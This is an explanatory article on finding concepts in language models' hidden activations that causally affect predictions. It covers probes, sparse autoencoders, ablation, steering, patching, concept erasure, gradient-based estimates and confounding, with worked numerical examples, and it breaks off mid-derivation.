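# Finding the concepts in a language model's hidden activations that cause its predictions

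## Background: activations, concepts and interventions

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns probabilities, either for the next word or, after further training as a classifier, for labels such as "positive" and "negative". In between, it computes long vectors of numbers called hidden activations. Concept discovery searches those vectors for features a person could name, such as a topic, a tone or a complaint about the acting. Causal concept discovery also requires that removing or changing the feature inside the model substantially affects the prediction.

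A film-review classifier might label "The directing is clumsy and I left before the end" as "negative". Its activations probably carry the information that the review discusses directing, and the later layers may compute the label partly from that information. Or they may compute it from "clumsy" and "left before the end", and the directing information is only correlated with what the model uses, because reviewers who mention the directing tend to be unhappy. Reading the activations isn't enough to tell which explanation is true, but we can find out by removing the directing information and letting the model finish its computation. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its method with a "Directing" concept in a sentiment classifier, and defines the concept's impact as the change in the prediction after the concept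 is removed.

### Layers, positions and the split model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each one, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector that is already there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the update in two steps, which come to this if h is the vector entering the layer:

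m = h + attention(h)

next h = m + feedforward(m)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, and as the channel through which the layers communicate. This description leaves out the normalisation steps, which rescale the vectors. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into logits, one raw score for each possible output, and the model converts these into probabilities.

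A hidden activation is identified by its layer and token position. Attention lets the vector at the token "end" hold information about "directing", eight words earlier.

To study one layer, researchers cut the model there and write it as two functions in sequence:

f = ψ∘φ, that is, f(x) = ψ(φ(x))

The first part of the model, φ, turns the text x into activations, and the second part, ψ, turns those activations into the prediction. For a text of T tokens, φ(x) is the list [φ(x₁), …, φ(x_T)], with d numbers for each token. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, used this split for image and text classifiers. They chose the layer by starting near the output and moving back until the concepts suited the user, reasoning that later layers hold more abstract features. When Zhao and colleagues applied the split to the pretrained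 transformers BERT and T5, they kept only one vector per text, the one the model uses to classify it.

All the methods that follow are post-hoc, meaning that they keep the weights of φ and ψ fixed. A researcher may train a small network beside the model but may not retrain the model itself. This excludes fine-tuning the model to make it easier to explain. It also excludes the concept bottleneck model, which *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes as a network with a layer in which each neuron stands for one concept, so the training data must have concept labels as well as task labels. Post-hoc methods are practical because people who already have a working model seldom want to rebuild it. Fixed weights also ensure that the same input always gives the same activations, so if someone edits the vector between φ and ψ, any change in the prediction comes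 from the edit.

### Why a concept is usually a direction

In the residual stream, it makes more sense to look for a concept along a direction than in a single coordinate of the activation vector. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behaviour, so the individual axes have no special standing. If r is a vector of length one, the dot product r·h gives the position of an activation h along the direction of r, and this position stays the same when r and h are rotated together. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares such positions to the settings of sliders, with thousands of sliders for each activation.

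The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Some early support came from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", suggesting that a single direction represented the change of gender. A related idea, superposition, is that a high-dimensional space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has axes, so a model can store more concepts than it has coordinates. The drawback is that each coordinate is then involved in representing many unrelated concepts.

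The hypothesis holds in some cases and not in others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples to the strong form, in which every feature is a direction. Days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral in several other models. The weak form, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute. The survey also describes an experiment on a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear classifiers reading the model's activations distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but "my stone" from "your stone" with 99%. Whether a concept looks like a direction can therefore depend on how the researcher phrases it. The survey recommends stating each claim for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset,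 and saying whether it concerns formation (the activation contains the feature in linear form) or use (ψ relies on it). The dispute about "directing" in the film review concerns use.

### Searching with labels and without

In a supervised search the researcher names the concept in advance and collects texts that have it and texts that lack it. The simplest way to get a direction from them is the difference in means, where h⁺ stands for activations from texts with the concept and h⁻ for activations from texts without it:

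w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

A probe is a small classifier that somebody trains to read the concept from the activation:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here p is the estimated probability that the concept is present, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b to make p match the labels as closely as possible, and the learned w is the concept's direction. The two methods can give nearly the same direction. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) derived a positive–negative direction from film-review adjectives. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the two methods' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction.

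Neither recipe uses ψ. High accuracy shows that the information can be decoded from the activations, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the information may be left over from earlier processing and never used again. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

An unsupervised search starts from a pile of activations and no list of concepts. Clustering will do for this, and so will principal component analysis, which picks out the directions of greatest variation. The most prominent tool, though, is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its encoder computes a strength for every dictionary entry, and its decoder adds the entries up:

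aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets most entries stay switched off for a given token. The vectors eᵢ and dᵢ and the offsets bᵢ and c are learned. One dictionary entry, with its activation value aᵢ and its decoder direction dᵢ, is a latent; many authors simply say "feature". Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs to minimise

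‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ‖dᵢ‖

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, the second penalises the use of many latents at once, and λ sets the balance between them. As with the probe, nothing in this formula refers to the prediction.

Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

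An SAE doesn't name its latents, so a person or another language model has to read the texts that activate a latent and propose a name. When the concept is known beforehand, a supervised method can work better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that difference in means detected concepts better than SAE latents did in two Gemma-2 models, using 144 machine-written training examples for each concept. The argument for unsupervised search is that it can find concepts for which nobody thought to write examples.

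### Interventions

An intervention replaces an activation h with a new value h̃ during a run, and the rest of the model then runs as usual. The causal notation for this is do(h ← h̃). A concept's influence is the resulting change in a specified output, such as the probability of "negative". Most of the experiments use one of three kinds of edit.

Ablation removes something. The crudest version sets the whole activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. To remove a single concept with unit direction r, one subtracts only the part of the activation that lies along r:

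h ← h − r(r·h)

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) applies this formula at every layer and token position, so that later layers cannot put the direction back. Steering adds a multiple α of a concept's direction w:

h ← h + αw

The interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. As *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines it, the model runs on the base, but with a chosen internal state set to the value it would have had on the source. Many authors call this activation patching. If s is the source's activation and the swap concerns only the direction r, the formula is

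h ← h + r(r·s − r·h)

For example, let h = (3, 4), s = (−2, 7) and r = (1, 0), so that the concept is the first coordinate. Ablation gives (0, 4). Steering along r with α = 2 gives (5, 4). The interchange gives (−2, 4), because it takes the first coordinate from the source s and keeps the second coordinate of h.

Tigges and colleagues tried all three interventions on sentiment. Ablating the sentiment direction removed 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying sentences from film reviews. Nearly half of that loss came from ablating at the commas alone, where the model had evidently gathered the sentiment of the preceding words. For steering, they started with a glowing review and added increasingly large negative multiples of the direction. The continuations became steadily more hostile and remained mostly coherent. They then swapped the sentiment value between paired reviews in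 Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. Swapping along a direction they had optimised for this purpose reversed the predicted sentiment in 53.5% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. This is good evidence that the model uses the optimised direction, though the swap failed in almost half the pairs.

Adding a large multiple of a steering vector can produce activations unlike any the model computes on real text, a concern Tigges and colleagues raise about their own steering experiment. An interchange carries less of this risk because it inserts a value the model computed on a real input.

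### From chosen concepts to discovered ones

Much of this work descends from a method for image classifiers. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), in which a person defines a concept by supplying examples, say photographs of striped things, along with random photographs for contrast. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets, and the vector v perpendicular to its boundary becomes the concept's direction. The method then asks how the logit z for a class, say "zebra", would respond to a tiny step along v:

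S(x) = ∇z(φ(x))·v

The gradient ∇z gives how fast the logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. Random photographs also yield a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random examples, and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ reliably from 0.5.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" used TCAV to show that stripes were important for predicting zebras and red for predicting fire engines. A more troubling result was that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". The paper also tested TCAV against a known answer by training networks on pictures with captions written into them, then removing the captions to see which networks had depended on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results.

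The score counts only the sign of S(x), so a concept that slightly raises the zebra prediction for every zebra photograph scores as high as one that determines it. The slope also describes the effect of a tiny step, which may be a poor guide to the effect of removing the concept completely. Yeh and colleagues added that high-scoring concepts may still be far from sufficient to explain the predictions. In their example, the output depends on whether an odd number of concepts is present, so someone who knows all but one of them can still only guess at chance. They also warned that concepts picked by people can carry confirmation bias, because users test what they already suspect.

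Kim and colleagues ended their paper by hoping for ways to identify concepts automatically. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) found candidate concepts in images by cutting the images into segments and grouping similar segments, but left text for future work. Yeh and colleagues learned the concept vectors directly, without grouping, by requiring that the model's predictions be recoverable from the concept scores. Zhao and colleagues found that removing concepts of this kind from language models often barely changed the predictions, so their method, HI-Concept, includes the size of that change in the training objective.

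## Measuring how much a concept changes a prediction

The measured effect of removing a concept depends on what replaces it, where in the model the change happens, and which output one measures.

### Treatment effects and the Causal Concept Effect

The basic definitions come from the statistics of experiments. A treatment T is something an experimenter can switch on (T = 1) or off (T = 0), and Y is the outcome. For a single unit u, such as one patient or one film review, the individual treatment effect is

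Yᵤ(do(T = 1)) − Yᵤ(do(T = 0))

The do-operator means that somebody sets T from outside instead of waiting to see which value it takes. Averaging over a population gives the average treatment effect:

ATE = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

The individual effect compares the same unit under different values of T, holding fixed everything about the unit that T does not influence. The average effect compares the same population under different values of T. In both cases, anything T influences can change. Comparing units that happen to have T = 1 with the rest generally gives a different number, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

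Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, applied this to image classifiers. They treat an image as the product of its concepts, I = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, ε), where each C is 1 or 0 for present or absent and ε covers all remaining variation. For a trained classifier f, the Causal Concept Effect of C₀ is

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)]

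This is an average treatment effect in which the classifier, the process g, the variation ε and all the other concepts are also held fixed. The definition assumes that one concept can change alone, an assumption that fails when two concepts exclude each other.

Goyal and colleagues tested CaCE on pictures of a single coloured bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the training pictures, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. Recolouring a bar did not change the trained network's prediction, so the CaCE of colour was zero. Colour's TCAV score was nevertheless 1.0, the maximum.

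### Changing the text or changing the activations

Removing the discussion of directing from a film review without changing anything else is much harder than recolouring a bar. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) points out that being able to observe everything in a neural network doesn't solve this problem, because nobody has written the counterfactual text. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, give the example of a political commentary. Changing the politician it discusses would also change the topics and the adjectives, while deleting the name would probably leave enough clues to identify the person.

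CausaLM therefore changed the representation of the text. Feder and colleagues gave a second copy of the language model BERT extra training that penalised it for retaining the concept. They could also train it to retain a correlated "control" concept. They estimated the concept's effect as the difference between the class probabilities from the original and altered representations. This was an early way to measure a concept's effect without counterfactual texts. It isn't post-hoc in the sense used here, because the extra training changes the weights and could alter more than the intended concept.

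With fixed weights, the individual effect of an edit h ← h̃ on an output quantity L is

effect = L(ψ(h̃)) − L(ψ(h))

A researcher can compute both terms exactly by running the same text twice, once with the activation edited and once without. This solves the problem of the missing counterfactual, but it measures a different effect from that of rewriting the text. A rewrite changes everything that φ computes from the words, at every position, while an edit leaves the text, the earlier layers and the rest of h as they were. If evidence about the directing also sits at another token, the edit leaves in place evidence that a rewrite would remove.

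### What to put in the concept's place

Let z be an activation's position along a concept's direction. Suppose z is +1 or −1 equally often and the model's probability of "negative" is p = σ(2z). A review with z = +1 has p = 0.881.

- Zero ablation sets z to 0, so p becomes 0.5, a change of −0.381.
- Mean ablation gives the same result, because the mean of z is 0.
- Resampling takes z from a randomly chosen text. Half the time z stays at +1 and nothing changes. Otherwise it becomes −1 and p falls to 0.119, a change of −0.762. The average is again −0.381.

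The three agree only because the example is symmetric. In a real model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an activation into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The difference this makes varies by model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy lost under the two ablations. The losses correlated at 0.988 or more in five model families whose mean activations were close to zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means often were not. Zeroing does not always have the larger effect. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing a set of language-related neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points,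 while giving them values from counterfactual inputs lowered it by 19.6.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain such gaps by distinguishing two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the text as a different text or as unlike any text it was trained on. To reduce spoofing, they replace the activation with the constant that keeps the model's outputs closest, on average, to the originals.

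One test of optimal ablation used GPT-2 small on a name-completion task, in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to" and should continue with "Ann". For the median attention head or feed-forward block, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. By this account, most of the damage measured by the usual ablations was spoofing. Optimal ablation is useful for measuring how well the model could do without a piece of information. An interchange is better suited to finding what the model would predict if the concept had its opposite value.

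### Erasing a concept by projection

Subtracting the part of h along one direction may not remove a concept, because several directions can each carry part of it. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to address this. INLP trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, removes the direction the classifier uses, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats. For a two-valued concept, each round removes one dimension.

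*LEACE* (2023) replaced the repetition with a formula. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) makes the smallest average squared change after which no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. This requires the activations with the concept and those without it to have the same mean. If the label c (1 or 0) is known for every text, the edit comes to

h̃ = h − w(c − c̄)

where w is the difference in means and c̄ is the share of texts with the concept. When the labels are unknown at the time of use, the edit, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it, is

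h̃ = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (h − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations. The factor Σ^(+1/2), an inverse square root of Σ, rescales the space so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P then picks out the concept's direction, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling. Erasing a two-valued concept removes at most one direction from the activations.

Erasure can remove too much or too little to measure a concept's effect accurately. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, imagine a language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Removing the direction for number still leaves 0.88 bits of information about number, because the choice of verb reveals it. Removing that information would require erasing the verb as well, and the measured effect would then include the verb's effect. Feder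 and colleagues similarly found that INLP overestimates effects because it does not protect correlated concepts. Erasure can also remove too little, because ψ is nonlinear and may use information that no linear classifier can read.

Guerner and colleagues also tried swapping the concept's component for one from a text where the concept has a different value, rather than deleting it. They tested this on restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one aspect, such as the food or the noise. Swapping gave better estimates of the effect than deletion with either INLP or LEACE.

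### Layer, position and output

Ablating sentiment at commas showed how much the token position matters. The layer also matters, because a late activation already contains the results of earlier steps. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words. If the input is corrupted, restoring the neuron's output alone brings back the prediction "Prize", but restoring the head's output alone does not. A large effect at a late layer therefore doesn't show where the concept was first computed.

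The choice of output quantity can change the measured effect just as much. In the running example, zeroing z when z = +1 always lowers the logit by 2, but if other evidence in the review adds 4 to the logit, p falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends using the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. On the name-completion task, with corrupted prompts made by swapping names, this measure detected both of the attention heads known to push against the right answer, while the probability of the right answer detected only one.

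Effects can be averaged over texts with or without their signs. Zeroing z lowers p by 0.381 where z = +1 and raises it by 0.381 where z = −1, so the signed average over texts is zero and the absolute average is 0.381. CaCE keeps the sign. CausaLM averages over texts, then adds up the absolute changes over the classes. A shift from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) therefore counts as 0.6, but opposite effects on different texts can still cancel. A signed average is right for finding an overall bias towards one label, but taking the absolute value for each text before averaging is safer for finding concepts that the model relies on.

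### Redundant concepts and compensation

Suppose a review contains two complaints, a = 1 and b = 1, and the prediction depends on max(a, b). Removing either complaint alone changes nothing, but removing both changes the prediction completely. If the prediction depends on min(a, b), removing either one has the full effect, so adding the two effects counts it twice. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend running the experiment in both directions. In the max case, inserting either complaint into a text that has neither changes the prediction, which shows that both matter.

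Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) replaced layer outputs with values from 15 other prompts and found this self-repair. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation was about 0.7 of the original contribution, so the ablation showed only about 0.3 of it. An ablation therefore measures the loss that remains after compensation, which can be far less than what the concept normally contributes.

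Removing several concepts at once would expose redundancy, but there are too many combinations to try them all. A dictionary of 10,000 latents has about 50 million pairs.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Even single edits become expensive when each needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in the language model Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with a first-order approximation. If an edit adds δ to h, and L is now the output quantity as a function of h, then

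L(h + δ) ≈ L(h) + ∇L(h)·δ

so the estimated effect is the edit times the gradient, ∇L(h)·δ. Removing an SAE latent means δ = −aᵢdᵢ, which gives the estimate −aᵢ(dᵢ·∇L). The gradient does not depend on which concept one removes. A single backward pass works from the output towards the input and yields the gradient at every layer and position on the way, after which each concept costs one dot product. Interchanges need one more forward pass, to collect the source's activations. TCAV uses the same slope but leaves out the size of the edit.

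In the running example, the slope of p at z = +1 is 2 × 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.210. Zeroing z changes it by −1, so the estimated effect is −0.210, slightly more than half the true effect. The estimate is too small because it uses only the slope at z = +1, and the curve gets steeper as z moves toward 0.

| Estimate of the effect of zeroing z | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient at z = 1 | −0.210 |
| The same plus a second-order term | −0.370 |
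| Gradient at the midpoint, z = 0.5 | −0.393 |
| Gradient integrated from z = 1 to z = 0 | −0.381 |
| Exact effect | −0.381 |

The integral is exact because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in height:

∫₀¹ ∇L(h + tδ)·δ dt = L(h + δ) − L(h)

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced this idea as integrated gradients, which follow a straight line between a baseline and the actual input. For one concept, the method has no advantage over making the edit. It is useful for dividing a total change among many concepts, but the shares are not the effects of ablating each concept separately. If L = ab with a = b = 1, moving both to zero along the line gives each a share of one half, but setting either one alone to zero lowers L by the full 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that the axioms used to justify the straight line already assume the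 type of path.

Saturation can make the first-order error much worse. If p = σ(10z), changing z from 1 to 0 changes p by −0.500, but the gradient at z = 1 predicts a change of only −0.0005. Kramár and colleagues found this failure in attention, where the weights come from a softmax, which also flattens at its extremes. They fixed much of it by recomputing the attention weights exactly before applying the gradient. They also found that the estimate can fail when a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel, because a small error in either one can then make a large total effect look small.

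The estimates can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that they were on average about twice the true effects and explained only 27% of their variance. Across 14 combinations of model and task, Zhang and Wang's *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) found that the error on the five most influential components ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of the true effects. Their second-order correction cut the error from 20% to 8% on name completion in Llama-3.1-8B, but raised it from 22% to 47% in Pythia-410M, where the edits were too large for a single step. Splitting each edit into five steps reduced the Pythia error to 18%. In one robot-control model, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and true effects.

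These results support using gradients to shortlist concepts and real interventions to check them. The checks remove false positives, but they miss any concept left off the shortlist because its gradient estimate is wrongly near zero. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reduces this risk by measuring some effects exactly and using the errors in their estimates to adjust the remaining ones.

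### Activations the model never produces

In the running example z is always +1 or −1, so zeroing it gives ψ a value that no text produces. Consider a second model with p = σ(2z + 6(1 − z²)). It makes the same prediction as the first model on every text, because the extra term is zero at z = +1 and z = −1. But zeroing z when it is +1 raises p to 0.998 in the second model, while in the first it lowers p to 0.5. The off-distribution objection to ablation is that the measured effect may reflect how the model behaves on impossible activations and be little guide to its behaviour on real ones.

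The usual fix is to insert only values from real runs. Resampling z gives −0.381 in both models. But combining a value from one run with the rest of the activation from another can still produce an activation that no real run would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. The paper also found that three common methods produce activations that diverge from the natural distribution: adding a difference in means, rebuilding activations with an SAE, and swapping learned subspaces.

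Some departures from natural activations are harmless, for instance when the later weights multiply them by zero. Others affect the network in ways that natural inputs never do. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which two hidden units detect class A and a third is inactive on all natural inputs. Adding the difference in means to either of the two class-B inputs changed the prediction to A, as intended, but for one of them the change came entirely through the third unit.

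Another approach is to check how far each edited activation is from natural ones. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) measures its distance from the average natural activation in standard deviations, allowing for correlations, and flags distances above 2. That threshold would be too strict for a long vector, because typical distances grow with the square root of the number of dimensions, even for natural activations. Grant and colleagues instead trained the intervention with a penalty for producing activations far from real ones that have the intended concept values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced this distance without making the intervention less accurate, though even a smaller distance can still activate an otherwise inactive unit.

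How much this matters depends on the claim. Guerner and colleagues deliberately combine concept values with contexts where they would not occur, to separate a concept from its correlates. That is reasonable for showing that a direction can control the output. But if the claim is that the direction explains the model's predictions on real reviews, the effect should also appear when the edited activations resemble those that real reviews produce.

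## Why a feature that predicts the output need not cause it

The concepts that best predict a model's output across many texts may have no influence on it, because the same input can produce one feature that the model uses and another that it doesn't use. Measuring causal influence requires editing the activations, or at least computing a gradient, which is more complicated than recording activations and outputs.

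### Confounding

Zhao and colleagues describe the problem with four variables. The input X produces two kinds of feature in the hidden activations: Z, which the later layers use to compute the prediction Y, and E, which they do not use. E and Z vary together because X produces both, so E correlates with Y without affecting it. In their example, hot weather (X) raises both ice cream sales (E) and exposure to ultraviolet light (Z), and the ultraviolet light causes sunburn (Y). Ice cream sales predict sunburn, but closing the ice cream shops would not prevent it.

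Suppose E and Z are each +1 or −1 equally often, they agree in 90% of texts, and the model's probability of "negative" is p = σ(2Z). The correlation between E and Z is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Since p takes only two values, the higher one when Z = +1, its correlation with E is also 0.8, and someone who knows only E can guess the model's label correctly in 90% of texts. But setting E to zero doesn't change p in any text, because p depends only on Z. Setting Z to zero changes p by 0.381, as in the earlier ablation example.

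A regression of p on E alone has a slope of 0.8 × 0.381 = 0.305. If this slope were a causal effect, changing E from 1 to 0 would lower p by 0.305. A regression on both features gives the correct effects here, 0.381 for Z and zero for E, because the features disagree in 10% of the texts. But this works only if Z has already been found, and it can't separate the two effects if E and Z always agree.

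Whether a feature belongs to E or to Z also depends on where in the model one ablates it. If only an early layer uses a piece of information, ablating that information changes the prediction only if one does so before that layer.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of whether the properties that are easiest to read are also the ones a model needs. They trained linear probes to read six grammatical properties from the vectors that BERT passes to its word-prediction layer. Then they removed each property with INLP, the repeated projection method, and measured how well BERT still predicted words. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

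| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
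| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation (0.085) with the effect of removing a property. That is too few properties to show that the two are unrelated in general. But probes detected phrase boundaries well and removing them did no harm, which clearly shows that information a probe can read need not be in use. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them by this point.

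In these runs, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the experimenters masked that word, as in BERT's original training, removing the phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4. So the model may use the boundaries slightly when it has to predict a word from its context alone.

The losses for the other properties are harder to interpret. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors destroys almost everything, whichever dimensions are removed. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the removed property back as an extra input and retrained the word-prediction layer. Accuracy recovered for five of the properties but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, which suggests that INLP had removed other information too. A follow-up, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic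 Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), found that random projections did more damage than INLP in two of three cases. This did not happen with LEACE or with mean projection, a method that needs less computation. Removing too much can exaggerate a loss but cannot easily explain why there was none, so the phrase-boundary result is more reliable than the large losses at the top of the table.

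The features that a single probe responds to most strongly can also differ from those to which the model's output is most sensitive. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer factual questions falsely. If w is the probe's direction and dᵢ is the decoder direction of SAE latent i, then |w·dᵢ| measures how strongly the probe responds to that latent. The paper ranked latents by this score and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each latent, as measured by the gradient. Only 22 latents were in the top 200 of both rankings, though chance would give about 2.

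They then ranked the latents on half the statements and ablated them on the other half. Ablating 28 latents that were on both lists reversed 12.2% of the answers. Ablating the same number from the probe's list alone reversed 8.5%, and ablating random latents reversed 1.0%. On the full data, ablating larger sets of shared latents reversed up to 27%.

The probe-only latents therefore had some influence. Their effect was weak partly because the score ignores how active each latent is. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 latents by a method that included activity, ablating them reversed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 latents with the highest |w·dᵢ|. A probe's weights alone give some information about what the model uses, but they are a poor guide.

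### What observed activations leave undetermined

Researchers commonly rank sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents by correlations, differences in class means or similar scores, then steer or ablate the highest-scoring ones. The steering method CorrSteer, for instance, selects latents by correlation. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that no score of this kind can in general determine what steering or ablating a latent will do.

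Suppose a researcher has observed two activations, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with outputs 2 and −2. The function L = 2h₁ fits both observations, but so does L = 2h₁ + th₂ for any number t, because the second coordinate, h₂, was zero both times. Adding (0, 1) to the activation leaves the output unchanged under the first function but changes it by t under the second.

For the general case, take the differences between all pairs of observed activations and let V be the set of directions one can build by combining them. Let ζ be any vector perpendicular to V, and let h₀ be one of the observed activations. Then the function

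L′(h) = L(h) + ζ·(h − h₀)

agrees with L on every observed activation, since h − h₀ lies in V. Every correlation, rank test, difference in means and probe coefficient is therefore the same for both functions. But an edit δ changes the output by ζ·δ more under L′ than under L. If δ has any part outside V, one can choose ζ along that part and make the effect any number at all, positive or negative.

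The proof allows L′ to be any smooth function, including ones that no transformer would compute. Knowing the architecture might rule some of them out, but computing a correlation doesn't use that knowledge. The argument also depends on how many dimensions the observed activations vary in, which is at most n − 1 for n texts. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, and in the median case more than 99.9% of the length of a steering edit lay outside the group's span. Larger groups would have reduced that share. Someone with the model's weights can avoid the problem, because one backward pass per prompt gives the slope of L in every direction, including the unobserved ones.

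### Three sources of error in a probe's prediction

Guo and colleagues also show exactly how a linear probe's prediction differs from the attribution, the first-order estimate of an edit's effect. Let S = r·h be the probe's score, and let β be the slope from a regression of the output on S. If an edit changes S by k on average, the probe-implied change in the output is ρ = kβ. The attribution α is the average of δ·∇L(h) over the prompts.

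Three more averages are needed: u is the average edit, γ is the average gradient, and v = cov(h, S)/var(S) is the change in the whole activation that usually accompanies a one-unit rise in S. For a single score, the result of Guo and colleagues comes to

ρ − α = s + c − e

s = k(β − v·γ)

c = (kv − u)·γ

e = average of (δ − u)·(∇L(h) − γ)

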